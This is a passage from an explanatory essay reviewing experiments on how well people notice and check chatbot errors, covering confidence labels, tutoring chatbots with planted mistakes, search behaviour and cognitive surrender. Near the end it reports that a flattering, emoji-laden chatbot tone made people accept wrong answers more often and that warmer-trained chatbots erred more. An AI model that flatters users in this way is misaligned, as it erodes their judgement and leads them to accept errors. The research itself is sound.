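We can convert *d* into the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, assuming both sets of ratings follow bell curves with the same spread. The gap between two such ratings averages *d* standard deviations, and its own standard deviation is √2 times that of the ratings. The chance is therefore Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With *d* = 0.16, this is Φ(0.11), or about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

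Under the same assumptions, such ratings would provide little protection. If users rejected every answer rated below a cut-off that excluded 10% of the right answers, they would catch about 13% of the wrong ones. The imaginary user in the earlier example, who also doubted 10% of the right answers, caught 60% of the wrong ones.

People were warier of the medical answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Among participants who saw some signal of the chatbot's confidence, medical answers were rated 3.60 on average, compared with 3.73 for gardening and 3.75 for physics. The gap between ratings of right and wrong answers did not differ significantly between topics, so people were warier of correct medical answers as well as wrong ones.

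Most participants also saw a factuality indicator, a cue shown with an answer to signal how much to trust it. Some saw a label rating the chatbot's confidence as high or low, in small text or a more prominent bubble, and some saw a percentage (85% or 30%). Others saw icons for sources, with or without a sentence such as "Plant experts agree". A control group saw only the answer.

After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, no type of indicator differed significantly from the others in its effect on how accurate people thought the answers were. But people rated answers marked as high confidence more accurate than those marked as low confidence, with averages of 3.77 and 3.62. The researchers had assigned these signals regardless of whether the answers were right, and the same participants' ratings of right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62. An arbitrary confidence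 signal therefore affected ratings as much as whether the answer was right. Confidence labels and source icons also produced slightly more trust than percentages did (*d* = 0.13 and 0.16).

Accuracy strongly affected participants' trust in the chatbot once they knew whether the answer was correct. Before the researchers told them, their trust ratings for right and wrong answers barely differed (*d* = 0.08). Afterward, the difference rose to *d* = 1.94, and the indicators no longer affected trust.

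The 55% figure is weak evidence of how well people judge chatbots in general. It comes from three topics with a single wrong answer each, and few people know the dose of labetalol. Participants saw screenshots of questions they hadn't asked. They only gave their impressions and had nothing to decide, which Warren and colleagues think may partly explain the small effects. The average could also hide a minority who caught the error easily, which would explain why ratings of the wrong answers were slightly more spread out.

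### Learning statistics from a chatbot that makes mistakes

People might do better when they need the answer and can look things up. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic each person was learning. In a setting that resembled an online course, learners worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot for help whenever they wanted.

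The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, had an online textbook and could search the web. Every reply had a button below it for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage its use. Even so, participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from Li's university.

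The detection rate may have been somewhat higher than 15%, since a learner could notice an error without reporting it. But learners clearly missed most of the errors. Learners who encountered errors solved 25–30% of the practice problems correctly, while a comparison group whose chatbot made no errors solved 60–66%. Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence in their ability, which suggests that some learners blamed themselves for the confusion.

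Interviews and survey answers helped explain why people with a textbook to hand didn't use it. Many checked a reply only if it seemed to conflict with what they already knew. Beginners know little that a reply could conflict with, and the chatbot's error may match a misconception they already have. Others, especially those new to the topic, assumed that the chatbot knew better. Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported more errors.

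Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Practice scores dropped more for women and for participants who knew less about statistics at the start. These differences between groups of learners are less certain than they would be in a fully randomised trial, because the researchers did not assign everyone to groups purely at random (a quasi-experimental design). The study had 177 participants and does not show why scores dropped more for women than for men.

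### Engineering students do much better

Deutsch and Oca's own experiment gave nearly the opposite result. They showed 38 engineering students four solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to multiple-choice physics problems, two in mechanics and two in electricity and magnetism. All the students had taken or were taking a course in at least one of the two subjects. Each solution consisted of an answer choice and a brief reason, and one solution in each subject was wrong. The students had to judge, without using AI, whether each solution was correct.

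Two students accepted the wrong mechanics solution and four accepted the wrong one in electricity and magnetism. These were 6 of the 76 judgements of wrong solutions, so the detection rate was 92%. The students were worse at recognising correct solutions, which they rejected in 16 of 76 judgements, a false alarm rate of 21%. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, these rates mean that a random correct solution would seem better than a random wrong one about 94% of the time.

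Engineering students in Deutsch and Oca's study were, by the paper's own counts, better at detecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, yet Deutsch and Oca conclude that the students "do not reliably detect" such errors. Their concern about confidence has more support, since several students who accepted a wrong solution were highly confident about it.

Students who used AI more frequently were worse at judging the four solutions, with a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as use rose. Students who felt more confident about spotting AI errors also tended to do worse, though that could be chance. Frequent use might dull people's judgement, or weaker students might use AI more. A survey of 38 volunteers at one university can't show which explanation is right.

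These students had several advantages over the statistics learners. They had studied the material, the problems were short, and they could work out the answer themselves to compare with the chatbot's. They also knew that judging the solutions was the whole task, and half of the solutions were wrong. For the statistics learners, looking for errors was secondary to learning the material. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most.

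### Some kinds of error are harder to notice

How a reader can notice an error depends on the kind of error. A false fact, such as an outdated deadline or a wrong dose, can be consistent with everything around it, so the reader has to already know the correct fact, or something close enough to make the claim look odd. A nurse who has never given labetalol might still hesitate at 2,000 mg twice a day, but most patients would have no reason to.

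Other answers break a constraint, a condition set by the user or the situation. Suppose someone asks for a nut-free cake and gets a recipe with almond flour. The conversation contains everything needed to spot the mistake, but people can miss even a flat contradiction. In experiments listed in Büttner's table, Barton and Sanford asked people where the authorities should bury the survivors of an accident. Between 26% and 46% noticed the problem when the accident was a plane crash, and 73% to 93% when it was a bicycle crash. Burial fits so well with plane crashes that many readers didn't think about the word "survivors". When the question referred to "the surviving dead", only 23% noticed anything wrong.

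Faulty logic is different because a reader can catch it by redoing the reasoning, as the engineering students could. Readers could have checked the wrong physics answer in the experiment by Warren and colleagues the same way, but as a group they rated the physics answers as highly as the gardening ones. Following an argument closely takes effort, and a long answer takes more. In a later experiment, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that learners detected more errors of logic when the chatbot was less wordy (*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*).

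To notice an omission, a reader has to know what a complete answer would contain. A chatbot answer could leave out Utah's fallback for voters who forget their four-digit identifier, and every sentence in it could still be true. Omissions are common in teaching as well. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined feedback that language models wrote on statistics exams and found that many of the faulty explanations were "not plain wrong but insufficient" given the question and the goals of the course.

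The same researchers separate errors that students can easily identify from convincing but wrong explanations that "silently" give them mistaken concepts. They expect the convincing ones to do more lasting harm. An obvious error wastes a student's time, but working out what is wrong with it might strengthen their understanding. Their expectation is reasonable, but they did not measure what the students learned.

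None of these experiments planted all four kinds of error in the same set of answers, so any ranking of how hard they are to notice is guesswork. False facts and omissions are probably the hardest for someone new to a subject, because noticing them takes knowledge the reader lacks. Careful reading alone can, at least in principle, reveal a broken constraint or a bad step in an argument.

### What prior knowledge can and cannot do

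Knowledge helps. Experts are less prone to the Moses illusion in their own field, according to research that Speckmann and Unkelbach cite, and the statistics learners who already knew more were harmed less by the chatbot's errors. But the Moses experiments also show that knowing the right fact isn't enough, because the reader has to recall it at the right moment.

Because of these two limits, a user who knows the relevant fact for half of a chatbot's factual errors should not expect to notice half of them. In the experiment with 200 Americans, people fell for about 52% of the distorted questions even when they knew the relevant fact, so they avoided at most 48%. If the same rate applied to chatbot errors, this user would notice at most 24% of them, unless something else raised their suspicions. This is a rough estimate, and the true rate could be quite different, since answering a trivia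 question isn't the same as reading an explanation.

Users may well know the relevant fact for fewer than half of errors, because people mostly ask about things they don't know. An engineering student just starting a mechanics course, for example, needs explanations more than one who has finished it, but is less able to judge them. Li suggests that teachers might hold chatbots back while students are first learning a concept and bring them in later, when students know the basics and are preparing for a test.

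## Deciding whether to question an answer

Users may check an answer because they suspect it is wrong, or because the subject matters enough to check anyway. In both cases, they have to decide whether checking is worth their time, and the evidence suggests that they usually decide against it.

### When a check is worth the effort

A check takes effort now and may prevent a loss later. It pays when

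*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Here *p* is how likely the user thinks the answer is to be wrong, *L* is how much they would lose from the error, *d* is the chance that a check would find the error, and *c* is the effort of checking, in the same units as *L*.

Suppose an Arizona voter thinks there is a 5% chance that the chatbot has her signature deadline wrong. She would pay $100 not to lose her vote, thinks a web search has a 60% chance of finding the current rule, and values the ten minutes it would take at $2.50. (These figures are invented.) The search is worth 0.05 × $100 × 0.6 = $3 to her, slightly more than it costs, so she should do it. If she put the chance of an error at 2%, the search would be worth only $1.20 and she should skip it. She would break even if the chance of an error were $2.50 ÷ ($100 × 0.6), or about 4%.

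The other terms can change the decision too. If she expects to find mostly outdated pages and lowers *d* to 40%, the check is worth $2, which is less than it costs, even though she is just as worried about the deadline. For a pub quiz, *L* is so small that almost no check is worth ten minutes.

For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI weekly or daily. Effort, stakes and the chance of error all came up in the interviews as reasons to check an answer or not. One person said that a confidence rating would help decide "how much research I should put in myself". Another would probably not open a source when in a rush. Several wanted more certainty about health than about simple questions. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this reasoning is.

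### Judging the chance of error by how the answer reads

The weak point in this account is *p*, the chance of a mistake. The voter has no list of the chatbot's past errors on Arizona election law, so she has to estimate *p* from her general impression of chatbots and from the answer itself. Because the answer is specific and well written, 2% seems about right to her. At the 12% error rate from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's June test, her check would be worth $7.20, nearly three times what it costs. The true chance was much higher still for this deadline, which most of the chatbots got wrong.

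A user can weigh the pros and cons of questioning an answer perfectly and still make the wrong decision, because she started with a mistaken estimate of how likely the answer was to be wrong. She based that estimate partly on the answer itself.

Readers in the experiment by Warren and colleagues could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Users who check only the answers that look doubtful would therefore catch wrong answers only slightly more often than if they chose at random, and they would miss most of the errors.

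Extra signals can lower *p* further without making the answer more likely to be right. One of the eight interviewees took a label reading "very confident" to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

Users can judge the stakes of a question more easily than the accuracy of the answer. A voter knows that her ballot matters even if she knows nothing about the answer. A habit of looking up every legal deadline can therefore catch errors that don't look suspicious, but it takes time even when the answer is right, and it misses errors in subjects that seem unimportant.

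### What people say they do

Most people say they check chatbot answers. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI system at least monthly. Of these, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did.

People could easily count as verifying answers "some of the time." The questionnaire listed seven ways to verify an answer, including discussing the topic with a friend or relative, and asked how often people used each one. The most common were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people had said online. Few people compared several chatbots or asked the chatbot how confident it was.

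When asked why they double-checked, 58.5% said they wanted accurate information for themselves, 52.2% wanted to be sure before passing it on, and 38.9% cited high stakes. The last figure is surprisingly low, since stakes should matter most under the cost-benefit account. But people could choose several reasons, and "accuracy for my own information" may have included concern about the stakes.

On a five-point scale, respondents' average agreement with "I don't fact-check AI responses unless the information seems obviously false" was 3.12, and with a statement about assuming that answers are accurate until proven otherwise it was 3.10. Both are almost exactly neutral. People who agree with the first statement will check an answer that puts Nixon on the Ark but not one that puts Moses there, because the Moses error doesn't seem obviously false. Nearly all respondents (95.4%) were at least somewhat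 confident in their ability to evaluate an answer's accuracy.

### What the records show

Records of behaviour give much lower figures. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine chatbots and judge how accurate the answers were. The researchers gave no instructions about the answers' references, and recorded how often students hovered over or clicked on them. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Students still gave the chatbots average satisfaction ratings that were generally above 4 out of 5.

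Twelve students is a very small sample, and some may not have needed a source to know why leaves change colour in autumn. But their whole task was to judge accuracy, which should have made them check more than usual.

People who are just looking something up click even less. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers the browsing of 900 American adults who agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. They clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages and on an ordinary search result in 8%, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

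These figures don't prove that the summary caused people to stop looking. Google shows summaries more often for long searches and questions, which may need less follow-up than other searches. Pew Research Center also reran the March searches in April to find out which ones produced a summary, so some people may have originally seen something different. Many answers don't need checking, because a mistake in them, such as the wrong age for an actor, rarely hurts anyone. Still, if only 1% of visitors open a source, they can't be catching many errors that way.

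Users can also check an answer by challenging the chatbot directly, and chat records can show how often they do. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used the company's own models to classify 9,830 conversations with Claude, each with several exchanges, from one week in January 2026. Users checked facts in 8.7% of them, questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%, and pointed out that Claude might be missing context in 20.3%.

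Users checked facts less often when Claude produced something that looked finished, such as a document or a working app. They gave more detailed instructions at the start of those conversations, but checked facts in only 5.5% of them, compared with 9.2% of the others. One explanation is that polished work seems not to need checking. Another, which Anthropic points out, is that people may test an app by running it, where the company can't see them.

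The same limit applies to the whole index, because the conversation doesn't show whether a user read an answer and then looked up the rule in a new tab. Many conversations also contain no facts worth checking. The true rate of checking is therefore higher than 8.7%, by an unknown amount. On the other hand, people who have long conversations with Claude are probably keener and more experienced than the average chatbot user.

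The survey and the records can both be accurate, because the survey counts people and the records count conversations or page visits. Someone who asks a chatbot 200 questions a month and looks up four of the answers verifies "some of the time" but leaves 98% of the answers unchecked. The 94.7% is therefore the wrong figure to cite as evidence that users catch errors.

None of these records separates right answers from wrong ones, so the few answers people check could in principle be the wrong ones. Experiments can test whether they are.

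### Accepting wrong answers to reasoning problems

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The right answer is 5 cents. Anyone can check it with a little arithmetic, so *c* is less than a minute of thought.

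Across three experiments, 1,372 people each worked on seven such problems, most of them with a chatbot they could consult or ignore. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short, confident explanation. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems.

When users consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they accepted that answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and in the remaining 7.1% of cases they rejected it but gave another wrong answer.

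Shaw and Nave call the first outcome cognitive surrender, which means adopting a chatbot's answer with little scrutiny. But the 73.2% partly reflects how tempting the wrong answers were. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot solved only 45.8% of the problems, so many who accepted "10 cents" would have reached that answer on their own. Some may also have thought hard and still found it convincing. The change in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. With a chatbot available, people solved 71.0% of the problems when it was right. When it was wrong, they solved 31.5%, 14 percentage points lower than without a chatbot.

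Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall noticeably when the chatbot happened to give them more wrong answers. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept wrong answers, and those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

In the third experiment, the researchers encouraged some participants to be careful by paying them 20 cents for each right answer, with an entry in a $20 lottery, and telling them after each problem whether they had got it right. The share of the chatbot's wrong answers that participants overrode rose from 20.0% to 42.3%.

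Participants with pay and feedback also accepted the chatbot's right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were not simply distrusting everything. If we treat each override as a judgement that the answer is wrong, and make the same bell-curve assumptions as before, a randomly chosen right answer would seem better than a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% of the time without pay and feedback and 81% of the time with them. People could evidently catch more errors than they normally bothered to.

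The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because the same participants got both. They still accepted well over half of the wrong answers. Time pressure had the opposite effect, and participants given 30 seconds for each problem overrode a wrong answer with the right one only 6.2% of the time.

### Losing "I don't know"

A user who doubts an answer can admit to not knowing, which is easier than checking. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit this when a chatbot offers an answer.

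In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Such details rarely appear in online text, and the model used in the experiments (Step 3.5 Flash) almost always got them wrong. Participants could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know.

The table gives the share of questions on which they did so. In the first experiment, participants could query the model live. In the later ones, they saw answers the model had given earlier, and in the fourth numbered study the answer appeared without their asking. "Money" means participants won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

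| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live answers | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no money | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4: answer shown automatically, no money | 35% | 1% |
| 4: answer shown automatically, money | 39% | 7% |

People with a chatbot therefore answered nearly every question but got fewer right. In the groups without money, they answered 9.2% correctly, compared with 27.5% for people who had no chatbot. So besides filling in blanks, the chatbot replaced answers that people would have got right on their own.

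The second study shows how inaccurate *p* can be. With money at stake but no chatbot, people's average confidence was 37.7 out of 100 and they got 33% of the questions right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With a chatbot, their average confidence was 73.5 and they got 17% right. If we read that rating as a probability, a typical participant expected to gain almost 5 cents by answering a question, but the average result was a loss of more than 6 cents.

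The wish to save effort can't explain why people copied an answer, because saying "I don't know" takes less effort. These people were right to answer given how sure they were, but they were far too sure.

Money helped somewhat. When the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with a chatbot consulted it less (4.5 times out of six, down from 5.3), said "I don't know" more often and got 16% right instead of 11%. In the fourth study, where everyone saw the chatbot's answer, accuracy rose from 7% to 14%, so people must have overridden the chatbot more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that a chatbot would weaken money's effect on how often people said "I don't know", but they found no sign of that. Money had a much smaller effect than the chatbot, but the sums were small, so higher stakes might do more.

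### Can it be rational to defer?

Both sets of experiments used chatbots that were wrong far more often than real ones. If a chatbot is right nine times out of ten and you would be right less than half the time, you should usually believe it. People who have learned this from months of ordinary use would apply the same sensible rule in an experiment, and would seem too trusting because the researchers had made the chatbot wrong so often.

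Shaw and Nave's results support this objection. In their first experiment, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it solved about 51% of the problems, compared with 46% for those who didn't. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, the chatbot would have to be wrong on about 64% of problems before they were better off without it. On the same assumption, people with a chatbot that was wrong on 10% of problems, a more realistic rate, would solve 67%. Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

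Marcoccia and colleagues reply that following their chatbot can't count as sensible delegation because it was almost always wrong. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because whether trust is sensible depends on what you know, and the participants had no way of knowing that the chatbot was weak on film details. When the researchers put the same questions to better models, including GPT-5.5, those models were often right on all but the hardest question, so someone used to them had decent grounds for expecting a right answer. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually correct.

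A stronger reply is that a chatbot's general reliability is a poor guide to whether it is right on a particular question. The chatbots that got most voting questions right still got the Arizona deadline wrong. A sensible user would defer on the kinds of question where the chatbot does well and be careful elsewhere, but would need to know which kinds those are. Participants in the film experiments were more confident with a chatbot than without one on questions where they should have been less confident. Participants in the reasoning experiments could have rejected more errors without losing right answers by thinking a little harder, as the results with payments showed, but they had little reason to make that effort when nothing was at stake.

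On balance, the objection succeeds as a defence of users. It isn't stupid or lazy to accept most of a good chatbot's answers unchecked, and it would be unfair to blame users for every error they miss. But the objection doesn't justify relying on users as a safeguard, because if it is rational for them to accept nearly everything, they will accept nearly all of the errors too. As models improve and *p* falls, fewer checks are worth the effort, so each remaining error is more likely to go unchecked (a later section discusses how rare errors affect vigilance).

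The cost-benefit account also leaves out possible harm to other people. A user who skips a ten-minute check and then passes a wrong deadline to 50 neighbours has considered only their own possible loss, not their neighbours'.

### Whether experience of errors teaches caution

If people start out too trusting, seeing a chatbot make mistakes might make them less so. Jones and colleagues ran experiments to test this. The first four of the five conversations gave the chatbot a record of right or wrong answers, and the fifth measured how much people relied on the chatbot.

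In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after every conversation, and a chatbot's earlier mistakes made them harder to persuade. On the last question, which they had felt unsure about, a chatbot persuaded 95% of them when its four previous answers had been right and 80% when two had been right, and it still persuaded 61% when all four had been wrong.

The second experiment was the same except that nobody told participants the right answers. The three chatbots persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of participants. Four consecutive errors made no difference to how much people relied on the chatbot. The third experiment randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and its last question was one they felt very sure about. It confirmed that people learned only with feedback.

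Some participants in the second experiment suspected that the chatbot was making mistakes. When asked afterwards how often it had said something incorrect, on a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the always-wrong chatbot an average of 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0. But they went along with the always-wrong chatbot as often as the always-right one.

Feedback made people more cautious but no better at spotting errors. On the last question of the first experiment, chatbots were no more persuasive when they argued for the truth (76%) than when they argued for a falsehood (82%), and the difference could be chance. People who had seen the always-wrong chatbot fail were no better at telling true claims from false ones. Feedback also made people rely less on an assistant that stated an answer with no argument to evaluate. People seem to have learned that the source was unreliable, which makes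 them reject its right answers along with its wrong ones.

Some evidence suggests that people pay closer attention when a chatbot has a mixed record. Their confidence matched the truth more closely after two right answers and two wrong ones than after four wrong ones, although Jones and colleagues treat this result cautiously. Participants in the reasoning experiments, who also saw a mixture and got feedback, did become more selective, but they had the advantage of being able to work out the answers themselves.

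People mostly learn to trust chatbots, because most answers are right. In the first experiment, 24 people used a chatbot that was right four times and then argued against a correct answer they had given. It persuaded 96% of them to abandon that answer. They had been unsure of it to begin with, as chatbot users often are.

A good record may increase a chatbot's persuasiveness more than a person's. In the fourth experiment, participants received advice from either a chatbot or another person and got feedback throughout. On the last question, chatbots with a perfect record persuaded 90% of participants, and those with a mixed record persuaded 55%. Human advisors persuaded 51% with a perfect record and 45% with a mixed one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

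People discover some chatbot errors in everyday life. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 81% said they had received false or inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. The errors they discovered probably include many of the obvious ones, so a user who learns from them may become wary of the wrong kinds of answer.

Feedback on the rest often comes late or never. The experimenters told people the right answer within minutes, one question at a time. To get similar feedback, an Arizona voter who fixes her signature on the Monday would have to learn that her ballot didn't count, then trace the problem to a chatbot's answer from the week before.

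## What happens when users do check

For *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne chose which answers would be wrong, let participants look things up anywhere, and logged the pages they opened. Participants checked wrong answers no more often than right ones.

### Six questions with the whole web available

The 199 participants, adults recruited online, each answered six multiple-choice questions. With each question, they saw an answer from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, including links to its sources. They could ask the chatbot further questions, press a button that opened Google results, or go anywhere else online, including to other chatbots. A browser extension recorded the address of each page they visited. The chatbot gave every participant three right answers and three wrong ones, with the wrong answers assigned to questions at random.

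The researchers wanted questions that real chatbots get wrong. They tried a public collection of questions that chatbots had failed, but newer models could answer most of them. So they wrote five of the six questions themselves, on subjects where websites contradict each other or a detail is easy to overlook. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer is the Champawat tigress, who hunted in Nepal and northern India, but the chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito. Another was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted 2009 (France) as correct and 2000 (Estonia) as wrong, though they concede that the answer depends on the wording.

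The table shows roughly what a typical participant did, as implied by the study's regression models.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the chatbot's answer | 70% | 45% |
| Chose a different answer, which was right | – | 25% |
| Chose a different answer, which was wrong | 30% | 30% |

Even with the whole web available, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers and rejected almost a third of the right ones. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, a randomly chosen right answer would seem better to them than a randomly chosen wrong one about two-thirds of the time. That is higher than the 55% for people who only saw screenshots, but the questions and participants were different, so the ability to check may not explain the difference.

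When participants rejected a wrong answer, they found the right one less than half the time. Picking at random from the three remaining options would have worked a third of the time.

### Checking depends more on the person than on the answer

Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for only some. Yet when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong. People seem to think they check more selectively than they do.

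In the regression for opening an ordinary web page, differences between people made up about 90% of the variation left after accounting for measured factors such as trust. The variance was 28.5 between people and zero between questions, and chance has a fixed variance of about 3.3 in this kind of model, so the share is 28.5 ÷ (28.5 + 3.3). Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect, so someone who checks one answer in ten will check only about one error in ten.

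Trust in chatbots was the best predictor of who checked. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open ordinary web pages and somewhat less likely to consult other AI tools. They were more likely to ask the same chatbot follow-up questions. One participant, who used ChatGPT all day, admitted to trusting it "kind of blindly".

People also opened ordinary pages more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Thinking a question was hard was associated with higher accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, lower accuracy when it was right, and slightly lower accuracy overall. But participants rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard because their search had turned up a contradiction.

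Knowing terms such as "hallucination" and "token" did not predict whether people checked the chatbot's answers. But when the chatbot was wrong, people who knew these terms tended to give more right answers, perhaps because people who knew more about chatbots were better at judging what they found. People who felt familiar with the topic tended to give fewer right answers in those cases.

### Why other chatbots seemed to help and web search did not

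Participants who consulted more AI sources (other chatbots and AI-written search summaries) gave more correct answers. The number of ordinary web pages they opened made no difference. Yazan and colleagues suggest that users check one AI tool with another, since a chatbot can search several websites and combine the results.

The evidence for advising users to consult a second chatbot is weak, because participants chose for themselves whether and where to check. People who consult a second chatbot may simply be more careful or better at answering questions. The researchers tested this and found that people who used AI sources more than others did were more accurate. But people were no more accurate on the questions where they used AI sources more than they usually did, which is where a benefit from the second chatbot should have appeared.

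Consulting AI sources was associated with significantly higher accuracy only when the first chatbot was right. If consulting them had any effect, it may have mostly reassured people about right answers, which reduces underreliance but catches few errors.

The poor result for web search needs the same caution. People who are unsure of an answer are more likely to search and also more likely to be wrong, which could hide a real benefit from searching. The questions were also unusually hard to answer by searching, because the researchers took every wrong option from misleading search results, so a hurried search could support any of them. Search should help more with a question such as a museum's opening hours, which one official page can answer.

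The extension recorded which pages people opened, but not what was on them or whether anyone read them. Many people also quit the study when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

### A friendlier version of the same answer

The researchers also varied the chatbot's tone. Half the participants saw plain answers, and the other half saw the same answers rewritten with emojis and emotional language, opening with "Amazing question!" and closing with an offer to explore the topic further.

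The regression implies that a typical participant agreed with a wrong answer about 35% of the time when its tone was plain and 53% when it was warm. Because the researchers assigned the tone at random, this comparison avoids the problems of the comparisons between sources. The warm tone did not detectably reduce accuracy, probably because many participants who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer chose another wrong one.

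The simplest reading of Yazan and colleagues' results is that a friendly tone makes people agree with a chatbot more in general. The estimated effect of warmth was 0.72 on the statistical model's scale when the chatbot was wrong and 0.66 when it was right. Yazan and colleagues stress that only the first effect was significant, but the second only just missed significance. Only seven participants mentioned the tone when explaining their decisions, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

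Warmth may also make the answers less accurate. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that chatbots trained to sound warmer made 10% to 30% more mistakes on important topics.

### When a search backs up the error

People who doubt a claim are usually advised to search for it online. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested that advice in five experiments on news articles, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. Americans judged whether articles were true, with or without encouragement to search first, and professional fact-checkers supplied the correct verdicts. The table shows how much searching changed the share of "true" judgements, in percentage points.

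| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1: new articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2: new articles, same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| 3: the same articles, 3 to 6 months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4: articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
| 5: separate groups, with searches recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

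Searching made people more likely to believe both true and false articles. In the second, third and fourth experiments, belief rose more for false articles than for true ones, so people may have become slightly worse at telling them apart. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their verdict to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called one true changed it to false.

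The fifth experiment points to an explanation. Belief in false articles increased mainly among people whose Google results included unreliable news sites. Those who saw only very reliable sites believed false articles no more often than people who hadn't searched. This comparison wasn't randomized either, because people's search terms partly determined which results they saw.

One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". None of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, while 63% of those with "engineered famine" did. The phrase appears mainly on sites that promote the claim. More generally, when people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of that difference arose because the search results included the original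 article, but most of it remained when the researchers excluded that article.

A chatbot user can make the same mistake by pasting a sentence from the answer into a search engine. Searching for "Arizona ballot signature five business days" would probably bring up more pages from the years when that was the rule. Leaving out the number of days and adding the year would be safer.

These experiments tested news articles, but chatbot errors are sometimes easier to catch with a search. Dubious publishers copy one another, so a false story leaves many traces online. A chatbot may invent something that nobody has published, and the user can then take the lack of supporting results as a warning. Searching is riskier when the chatbot has repeated a mistake or an old rule that is already on the web.

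Searching can also reduce belief. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after an internet search, and their average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had already rated the videos as not very credible before searching, and scientists and health agencies had published a lot about the pandemic.

A small experiment on chatbot answers found the same trade-off as the news experiments. Huang and Hong (2025), in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, had 15 people judge 30 ChatGPT answers about Alzheimer's disease, then judge them again beside ten Google results. The search results cut the false alarm rate from 30% to 23%. They also cut the detection rate from 50% to 27%, counting "I'm not sure" as a rejection, though this fall could be due to chance because only two of the 30 answers were wrong. The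 time spent on each answer doubled to 82 seconds. People who clicked on more links accepted fewer wrong answers.

### Cited pages and second opinions

One of ChatGPT's two errors was the claim that tremor is common in Alzheimer's disease. The Google results listed tremor as a symptom of Parkinson's disease but did not state that it distinguishes Parkinson's from Alzheimer's. Only three of the 15 participants marked the answer as incorrect. A reader who finds matching words on a reputable health page can easily take the claim as confirmed.

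Pages that a chatbot cites can mislead in the same way. The European Broadcasting Union's 2025 test of news answers found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions. That figure doesn't show how often a cited page fails to support the sentence beside it, but it does show that a link doesn't guarantee support. In the Munich case, the first source listed under Google's accusation didn't mention the publisher.

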